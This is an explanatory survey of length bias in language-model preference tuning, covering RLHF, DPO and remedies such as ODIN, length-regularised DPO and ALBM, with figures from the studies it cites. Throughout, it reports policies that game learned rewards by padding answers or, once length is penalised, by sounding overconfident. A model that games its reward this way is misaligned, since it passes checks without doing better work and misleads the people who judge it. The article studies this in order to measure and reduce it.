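# Length debiasing in preference tuning and how much of the gain survives it

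## How preference tuning makes answers longer

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate example answers. When a judge compares answers from before and after tuning, the tuned model usually wins more often than it loses, but it also tends to write longer answers. People often pick the longer of two answers, and so do many of the language models now used as judges in their place, so it is hard to tell how much of the tuned model's advantage comes from length.

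In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used paid labelers' choices between summaries to tune models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Tuning made the summaries longer. Length accounted for about a third of the gap between the tuned 6.7-billion-parameter model and one that had learned only from example summaries. Labelers still preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length, which lowered the figure by about 5 points. But the task asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which leaves far less room for padding than chat answers have.

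### From preference pairs to a tuned model

Most pipelines begin with supervised fine-tuning: developers train a pretrained model on example answers, and the result is the SFT model. The SFT model then writes two answers to each prompt $x$, and annotators pick one. The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

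$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $r$ is an answer's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%; a lead of one point gives about 73%. A reward model $r_\phi$, a network with parameters $\phi$, learns its scores by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

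on average over the pairs. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's, whatever the reason for the rise. If annotators picked the longer answer more often than not, a reward model can lower its loss by giving points for length.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy ($\pi_\theta$), to maximise

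$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to the ones the reward model was trained on. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). When the whole procedure starts from human choices, it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

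Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. The best possible policy for the objective above has a known formula, and turning that formula around expresses the reward through the policy: it equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a score that the policy itself assigns to an answer, the implicit reward:

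$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with this score in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

In the implicit reward, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer under the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the fixed reference model, and $\beta$ has the same role as before. The implicit reward is positive when the policy gives the answer a higher probability than the reference model does. Training pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above the rejected one's.

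Direct preference optimization (DPO) also makes answers longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) examined two sets of preference data in which chosen answers were barely longer than rejected ones. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in a set of assistant dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. The models they tuned on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data.

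Researchers usually score a tuned model by its raw win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a baseline model's. Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly replaced them with language models. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback with language models, put the cost of a thousand comparisons at $12, against $300 for crowdworkers.

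### Three places where length bias gets in

Length bias is a tendency to favour longer answers more than their content warrants. It can enter through the annotators' choices, the learned reward and the judge that scores the tuned model's answers.

Annotators' bias toward longer responses depends partly on their instructions. The crowdworkers who labelled data for *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer responses. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers told labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget, and to judge whether a 100-token summary used its 100 tokens better than a 200-token summary used its 200. With these instructions, length had no significant effect on judged quality.

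A reward model can exaggerate any skew in its annotators' preferences. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to magnify one surface feature at a time, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, and collected human and model preferences on the same pairs. On average across five features, including length, the magnified feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

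Language models used as judges also favor longer answers, to varying degrees. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. On summaries, however, Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive ones than humans did. Also asking GPT-4 which summary was more concise generally brought its win rates closer to the human ones.

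More recent model judges differ in their preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, nearly three times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3-70B chose the longer answer more often than the shorter by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. GPT-4o was close to neutral, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer more often by 12 points. In the multilingual benchmark *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when human annotators called a tie but the model judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, in one set of medical questions, judges ranked answers 1.31 places higher for each doubling in length, though longer medical answers may also contain more of what a doctor would want to see.

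A bias shared by the reward model and the judge is especially harmful because their errors appear to confirm each other. Suppose training adds a hundred words of padding to the answers without changing their substance. A length-biased reward model scores the new answers higher, so training appears to have worked. A judge with the same bias also prefers them, so the win rate, which was supposed to be an independent check, rises too. Only an unbiased judge or a comparison at equal length would reveal that the answers have not improved. The overlap between reward and judge can be nearly complete. *AlpacaFarm* used the same pool of 13 simulated annotators to label the training data and score the results, except that a quarter of the training labels were flipped at random. There is also no single length bias to measure, because estimates of how far a reward relies on a feature depend on who labels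 the data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Later remedies act at different points. ODIN changes the reward model, length-regularised DPO and SimPO change the direct preference loss, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts the evaluation score. Before any of them existed, one group tried to measure how much of the gain came from length.

### How much of the reward gain was length

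In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran standard PPO on Llama-7B with three preference datasets, and answers grew longer on all three. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with upvotes determining the preferred answer. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

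To measure how much of the reward gain remained at equal length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token buckets and compared the average reward before and after PPO in each bucket. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its number of answers, and divided the result by the total reward gain.

A hypothetical example with two length buckets shows how this works. The SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average reward of 1, so its overall average is 0.2. After PPO, it writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1, which raises the overall average to 0.9. Reward rose by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each bucket, so 14% of the gain (0.1 / 0.7) remains at equal length. The other 86% came from writing more long answers and fewer short ones.

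| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length in tokens, after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left within buckets | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT model, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

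The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few buckets held both kinds. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers much closer to their original length, and found shares of 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. The order of the datasets did not change, and the broad conclusion for WebGPT and RLCD still held. Stack's share is higher partly because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little room to lengthen them.

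They then threw the reward model away and put a formula in its place:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $L$ a target of 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks when the answer hits the target and takes no account of what is in it. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators compared the resulting policies with the SFT model on 500 held-out prompts per dataset, and the win rates came within two points of those for the learned reward. As far as this judge could tell, a reward model with tens of thousands of preferences behind it was worth about as much as a ruler.

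One baseline suggests that the judge was not just counting words. When the researchers drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, those answers did well on Stack but had win rates of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. On WebGPT they averaged 141 tokens, while the length-only policy averaged 118 and won more often. Length-only training had therefore changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains this. Repetitive padding is improbable under the SFT model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model may add description instead. Without the penalty, the length-only policies wrote even longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, and their win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The experiment is better evidence that the learned reward added little than that length accounts for much of quality.

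Most of the increase in length seems to start in the reward model. Annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD, a mild skew. Yet among answers to the same prompt, reward correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. WebGPT had the mildest skew and the strongest correlation. Tracking individual pairs through training showed that reward models learned little from most of them, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favored the longer answer. Reward models can learn length easily when the rest of a preference is hard to learn. A reward model for harmlessness did not favor longer answers, perhaps because the harmless answer is often a short refusal.

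Their attempts to stop the lengthening had mixed results. Changes to PPO (a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a penalty on length, discarding long samples) mostly gave shorter answers than standard PPO. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judge rated the answers about equal to standard PPO's. But answers were still longer than the SFT model's, reward was always lower than under standard PPO, and penalising or discarding long answers often kept reward from rising at all. Changing the preference data worked better on Stack. When the pairs were balanced so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and beat standard PPO's 57% of the time. The same balancing on WebGPT cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

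Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since a longer answer can be more informative. They group answers into buckets by length, which cannot show whether the added length is informative. An answer that is longer because it explains more still counts as a length gain.

These results come from 2023 models, most with 7 billion parameters, though reward models with 13 billion were only slightly more accurate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still ranks the exploitation of style, especially length, as the most common way for a policy to raise its reward without getting better. However, the direction of the bias varies between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7%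 of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. Four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One from AllenAI picked the correct solution 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. On pairs like these, a fixed length penalty would help DeBERTa find the short correct solutions but make the AllenAI model miss even more of the long ones.

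## Removing length from the reward model

The simplest way to stop a policy from padding its answers is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha |y|$ from the reward during reinforcement learning, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant that developers choose. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because the relation between reward and length changes as the policy changes, so a value that suits the start of training may be too small or too large later. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues tried to remove length from the reward model's score before reinforcement learning begins.

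### How ODIN splits the reward

Developers usually build a reward model by putting a new linear layer, called a head, on top of a language model. The language model turns a prompt and an answer into a vector of features $h(x,y)$, and the head turns that vector into one number. ODIN puts two heads on the same features, one for quality and one for length:

$$r^Q(x,y) = W_Q\,h(x,y), \qquad r^L(x,y) = W_L\,h(x,y)$$

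The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_w) + r^L(x,y_w) - r^Q(x,y_l) - r^L(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Only the sum of the heads' outputs has to fit the annotators' choices, so the length head can account for the choices that follow length. A single head that had to avoid length would need to fit those choices using some other feature.

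A second term tells the heads which job is whose. With $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation across a training batch, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_L(x,y) = \big|\rho\big(r^Q(x,y), |y|\big)\big| - \rho\big(r^L(x,y), |y|\big)$$

Its minimum is −1, reached when the quality head's correlation with length is zero and the length head's is one. A third term, $\mathcal{L}_O = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles, so that the heads use different directions in the feature space.

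There is a cheap way to satisfy both added terms: set all the quality head's weights to zero and leave the ranking to the length head. Chen and colleagues normalise both weight vectors before computing the losses, which rules this out. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(x,y_w) + \mathcal{L}_L(x,y_l)\big] + \lambda_O\,\mathcal{L}_O$$

with both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ set to 1. After training they throw the length head away, and the policy maximises $r^Q$ alone.

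### Comparing policies at the same length

The experiments started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2 on user-shared conversations. The researchers trained the reward models on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO and ReMax, a lighter algorithm without PPO's value network. ReMax compares each sampled answer's reward with the reward for the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most likely next token. GPT-4 then compared the tuned policies with Vicuna-7B on 300 open-ended prompts from the LIMA test set, with each pair shown in both orders. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so 50 means equal wins and losses.

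Because GPT-4 may itself be biased toward long answers, the researchers trained many policies with different settings and plotted each checkpoint's win score against its average answer length, rather than comparing single scores. The best scores at each length form the Pareto front. A method that only lengthens answers moves along the front, while one that improves answers at a given length raises it.

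Tuning the reinforcement learning helped somewhat. A heavier KL penalty kept answers short but pulled scores back toward the SFT model's. Tighter PPO clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, raised the front by about 2.5 points when rewards were uncapped. Capping the reward worked at some thresholds and hindered learning at others. The explicit length penalty also raised the front, but less than ODIN did, in a comparison with fewer runs.

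At average lengths of 210 tokens and above (Vicuna-7B averages 220), ODIN's front lay above the baselines' under both PPO and ReMax, even though the baselines included runs with capped rewards and length penalties. A front is a maximum over many runs on the same 300 prompts, so chance raises it, and the effect grows with the number of runs. This favored the baselines, which had the larger tuning budget.

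Eight college students also compared ODIN policies with length-penalised ones at three matched lengths, on 60 prompts each. They preferred ODIN at every length, and by a wider margin when answers were longer. Their guidelines listed efficiency and brevity among the criteria, which favors whichever method wastes fewer words. On capability benchmarks, ODIN policies stayed within 0.2 points of Vicuna-7B on BBH, DROP and MMLU. They gained about 2 points on TruthfulQA, compared with about 1 for policies trained on the ordinary reward model.

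### What a zero correlation shows

On held-out preference pairs, the quality head's correlation with length was −0.03, and its rank correlations were below 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though length was a useful predictor in these pairs, where annotators had chosen the longer answer 66% of the time.

ODIN's quality head was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on pairs where the chosen answer was longer (82.4% against 86.8%). It was more accurate where the rejected answer was longer (45.4% against 39.3%), but still below chance. These figures imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and the quality head in about 73%, still more often than the annotators did.

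A reward model can lower its correlation with length and still prefer the longer answer within each prompt, because the correlation pools answers to different prompts. Bradley–Terry training doesn't constrain the overall level of reward for each prompt, so the model can lower the pooled correlation by giving lower scores to every answer on prompts that draw long answers. The policy chooses only among answers to the same prompt, so the length preference would still affect it in full.

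A reward can also depend on length along a curve and still have zero correlation with it. The length-only reward that Singhal and colleagues used peaks at a target length, so it has zero correlation with length if the answers are spread evenly around the target.

Lamparth and colleagues measured the gap between pooled and within-prompt correlation. They had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and let a reward model pick the best, testing five reward models and two published remedies. One remedy, a 2025 calibration method from Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the five reward models had switched from favoring longer answers to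 favoring shorter ones. On school maths problems, the within-prompt correlation also rose, and AllenAI's reward model picked a correct solution 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

The other remedy is mechanistic reward shaping, from *One Bias After Another*. It works on the reward model's internal activations and needs no retraining. The researchers collect pairs of correct answers to the same question, one verbose and one concise, and average the final-layer activations of each kind. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then remove that direction from every activation $h$ before the head computes the score:

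$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p$$

In the 64-answer test, this cut the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 on the maths problems. The length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate at equal length, favored the corrected picks for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, AllenAI's, it fell to 46.2%. Maths accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% on average, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five. The comparison also gives this method an advantage, because the two papers share three authors and they ran the rival calibration at a single untuned setting.

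The newer reward models prefer concise maths solutions, which the researchers attribute to training data curated against verbosity, but this preference does not extend to every kind of prompt. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, still gave higher scores to longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.267. Removing the verbosity direction raised the correlation slightly, to 0.305, while in DeBERTa it lowered the correlation from 0.611 to 0.067. A reward model can therefore favour longer answers on one kind of prompt and shorter answers on another, so a correction that subtracts the same amount everywhere will be wrong on at least one of them.

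### Prompts that call for long answers

Even removing length perfectly might be a mistake, because a request to explain something from scratch usually needs a longer answer than a request for a date. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that ODIN and similar methods suppress length equally for both kinds of request. They trained reward models on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B and compared ODIN with length-balanced data, which had worked for Singhal and colleagues on Stack.

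Their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt. It outputs a weight $g(x)$ for the length reward:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

| | Ordinary reward model | Balanced data | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Rank correlation of reward with length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
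| Errors where the chosen answer was longer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors in the remaining pairs | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Mean answer length after PPO, in tokens | 261 | 125 | 206 | 228 |
| Wins / losses against ordinary policy | n/a | 25% / 45% | 28% / 31% | 37% / 28% |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs with a longer chosen answer "length-sensitive" and present the rise in errors there as harm to prompts that need long answers. But they sorted the pairs by whether annotators chose the longer answer, not by whether the prompt needed one. Any method that stops rewarding length will make more errors where annotators chose the longer answer and fewer where they chose the shorter one, whether or not the extra length made the answers better. The fall in overall accuracy is also ambiguous, because if annotators have a length bias, a reward model that shares it will predict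 their choices better.

The policies are better evidence. GPT-4o, the judge, preferred ALBM's answers to the ordinary policy's even though they were 33 tokens shorter, and rated ODIN's about even with the ordinary policy's. But ODIN's answers were shorter still, and the comparison used one checkpoint per method rather than a front, so ODIN might do better at 228 tokens. In another re-implementation, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, ODIN lowered the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%, but that policy also scored below its own SFT model, so the training may have failed.

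ALBM's advantage over the ordinary reward model is not stable either. Its accuracy was 63.3% on Llama-3-8B, against 64.5% for the ordinary model, and 62.9% against 63.3% on Vicuna-13B, though it beat ODIN on both. Varying the weight given to length by prompt seems right to the extent that annotators want different lengths for different prompts. If they simply like long answers more on some prompts than on others, the third head will learn that too.

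### Where the pressure goes

Reward models have weaknesses besides length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, the accuracy of the five reward models dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. If longer answers no longer raise the reward, a policy may learn to raise it by sounding certain. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when removing one bias from the reward leads the policy to exploit another, with no gain in true quality.

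One experiment used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an explicit length penalty. GRPO compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. The reward was the Skywork-Llama-8B score minus $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. The experiment included three values of $\lambda$, with four policies trained from different random seeds at each value, for 600 steps per policy.

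| | Before tuning | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (free answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At the higher setting, the policies also expressed more confidence and were wrong more often, and their stated confidence predicted correctness less well. Tuning without a penalty had none of these harmful effects, so the penalty is the likely cause. Scores on MMLU, one of the benchmarks that had stayed flat for ODIN, did not reflect these problems. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy dropped its answer when the user pushed back, showed no significant change.

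The loss of accuracy is better established than its cause. Confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for the final accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty removes hedges first because they use tokens and reward models already score them low. They did not check whether the policies' rewards came to depend more on confidence, and accuracy would also fall if the penalty simply damaged the policy. The experiment covers one policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and a fixed penalty per token. Nobody has reported the same measurements for a policy trained on ODIN's quality head.

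Their theorem explains why the usual checks would miss such a failure. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, its confidence and its true quality, and a remedy deletes the length term. In the simplified setting of the proof, where features follow a normal distribution, deleting it shifts the tuned policy's average on feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\rho_{1j}}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_{1j}$ is the correlation between length and feature $j$ in the reference model's own answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the reference model's longer answers tend to be better, quality falls. If they tend to be worse, quality rises. If they tend to be more hedged, the tuned policy becomes more confident.

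A benchmark of fixed test answers contains none of these correlations, because other models wrote the answers. Lamparth and colleagues construct four reference models and pair each with the same reward model, remedy and benchmark. Two of the tuned policies improve and two get worse, and the second bias also shifts in one that improves and one that gets worse. Every benchmark score is the same in all four cases, even if the benchmark includes each answer's true quality.

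The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, that rewards and features are bounded, and that no feature duplicates another. It also assumes that the test answers do not come from the reference model, because if they did and $\beta$ were known, reweighting them would give an estimate of what the tuned policy will do. The definition of redirection covers any change in the second bias. In the proof's examples that bias shrinks, although flipping a sign would make it grow.

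The theorem rules out a guarantee, but fixed benchmarks can still be informative. In one experiment the paper cites, the accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies trained with PPO performed, and 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference tuning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the fall appeared only in the reviewers' own 64-answer test. Twelve, including ODIN, reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. In the remaining thirteen, the evidence did not establish whether the remedy had improved the policy at all. None of the 30 met the standard for a confirmed success. That standard is demanding because it requires a list of every feature that should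 not matter, and missing it is not evidence of failure.

The paper proposes measuring the tuned policy's own answers. Developers would use the corrected reward model to select among answers or to run a short round of reinforcement learning, starting from at least two unrelated reference models. They would then report changes in length, stated confidence and sycophancy alongside an independent measure of quality. They would also report how much the correction shrank or stretched the reward scores, because halving the scores has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty. A second theorem shows that these measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, which follows almost directly from how the paper defines them. The result covers only the measured features, and the policy may exploit others.

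## Penalising and normalising length in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so developers cannot add a length head like ODIN's or subtract a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. They have to correct for length in the loss instead. Two research groups proposed different ways to do this in the spring of 2024. Length-regularised DPO penalises each token, while SimPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens instead of the total.

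### A price on each token

Park and colleagues started from the objective behind DPO and subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward behind the annotators' choices, including any liking they have for length. The policy that maximises this objective is

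$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels, as it does in DPO. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss with one addition inside the sigmoid:

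$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The penalty now has a plus sign because the loss measures how well the policy and length together explain the annotators' choices. If the chosen answer is longer, its length explains part of why it was chosen, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. ODIN's length head does the same job in a reward model, but it learns its weight from data, while $\alpha$ is a constant that developers set.

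Length regularisation changes how much weight each pair gets in the policy update. That weight is $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the whole expression inside the loss's sigmoid. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, the answers differ by 100 tokens, and their implicit rewards are equal. Standard DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. Length-regularised DPO gives it $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$ if the chosen answer is longer and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ if it is shorter.

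A given $\alpha$ penalises length more heavily when $\beta$ is smaller. In the formula for the optimal policy, each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$ if the reward stays the same. With $\alpha = 0.01$, each extra token cuts the probability by about 2% at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 18% at $\beta = 0.05$.

Preference data cannot determine what $\alpha$ should be. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, put a learned bias for each annotator in the same place inside the sigmoid. They prove that the votes determine how the annotators' biases differ from one another, but not the average bias. The votes would be the same whether longer answers really are better or every annotator overrates them by the same amount. Someone therefore has to decide how much credit length deserves, and the paper's default is to aim for the reference model's rate of long answers.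 On MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 identified annotators, the method removed about half of the length that DPO adds, with no loss in judged quality.

### Equal length or equal β

Park and colleagues tested the penalty on Pythia 2.8B, a small open research model, using the assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries on which plain DPO had doubled answer length. They trained policies with and without the penalty, at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and sampled 256 answers from each. GPT-4 compared these answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. The penalised policies wrote slightly longer answers than the SFT model but much shorter ones than the plain DPO policies.

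At equal $\beta$, the penalty did not significantly change the win rate, which rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries. But penalised policies with $\beta$ at 0.05 and 0.1 had win rates up to 20 points higher on the dialogues and 15 on the summaries than the unpenalised policy with $\beta$ at 0.5, whose answers were about as long.

The 20-point figure in the paper's abstract depends heavily on the baseline. At $\beta = 0.5$, a policy writes short answers because the KL penalty keeps it close to the SFT model, which also limits what else it can learn. The length-penalised policies had moved significantly further from the SFT model. The comparison shows that penalising length works much better than raising $\beta$ for a developer who wants short answers, but not that adding the penalty to a given training run would gain 20 points.

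The equal-$\beta$ result is still encouraging. If GPT-4 favours long answers, the penalised policies lost that advantage and must have offset it in some other way. But with 256 answers, a 90% interval around a win rate near 50% is about ±5 points, so the test could have missed a modest drop in win rate.

Checkpoints from two epochs of training on the dialogues, at $\beta = 0.1$, suggest how the penalty might help. Within the first tenth of an epoch, standard DPO's win rate peaked and its answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. The penalised policy improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which a biased judge prefers, and then fails to learn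 subtler features.

The results were less dramatic in a smaller experiment that used UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4, to tune Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. The penalty shortened answers from 276 tokens to 269 and left the score on MT-Bench, an 80-question test marked out of ten, almost unchanged at 6.50 against 6.48.

### Length bias on the policy's own answers

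Chosen answers in the two original datasets were barely longer than rejected ones, so it is not obvious why DPO lengthened answers so much. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. On answers from the preference data, the reward barely correlated with length, and under a strong penalty the correlation was negative. But on answers the policy had written, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward. The penalised policies showed this pattern too.

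A developer who checked the implicit reward only on preference pairs would therefore see nothing wrong. The policy's answers are longer than most answers in the training data, and at those lengths no annotator's choice constrains the reward. This resembles the way a separate reward model fails when reinforcement learning leads the policy to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, even though DPO never samples from the policy during training.

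But some of the correlation is probably arithmetic. The implicit reward adds up, over all tokens, the log of the policy's probability for each token divided by the reference model's. On text the policy wrote itself, these terms are positive on average, because the policy tends to pick tokens it considers more likely than the reference model does. Longer responses therefore tend to have a higher total, even if the policy has no preference for length. The 30% to 46% figures measure how closely the score follows length, not how much of the lengthening the score caused.

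Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeated the measurement on the Reddit summaries with Pythia models of three sizes. The implicit reward followed length most closely in the 1-billion-parameter model and in policies that a strong KL penalty had kept near the reference model. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference model, relies on the simplest feature available.

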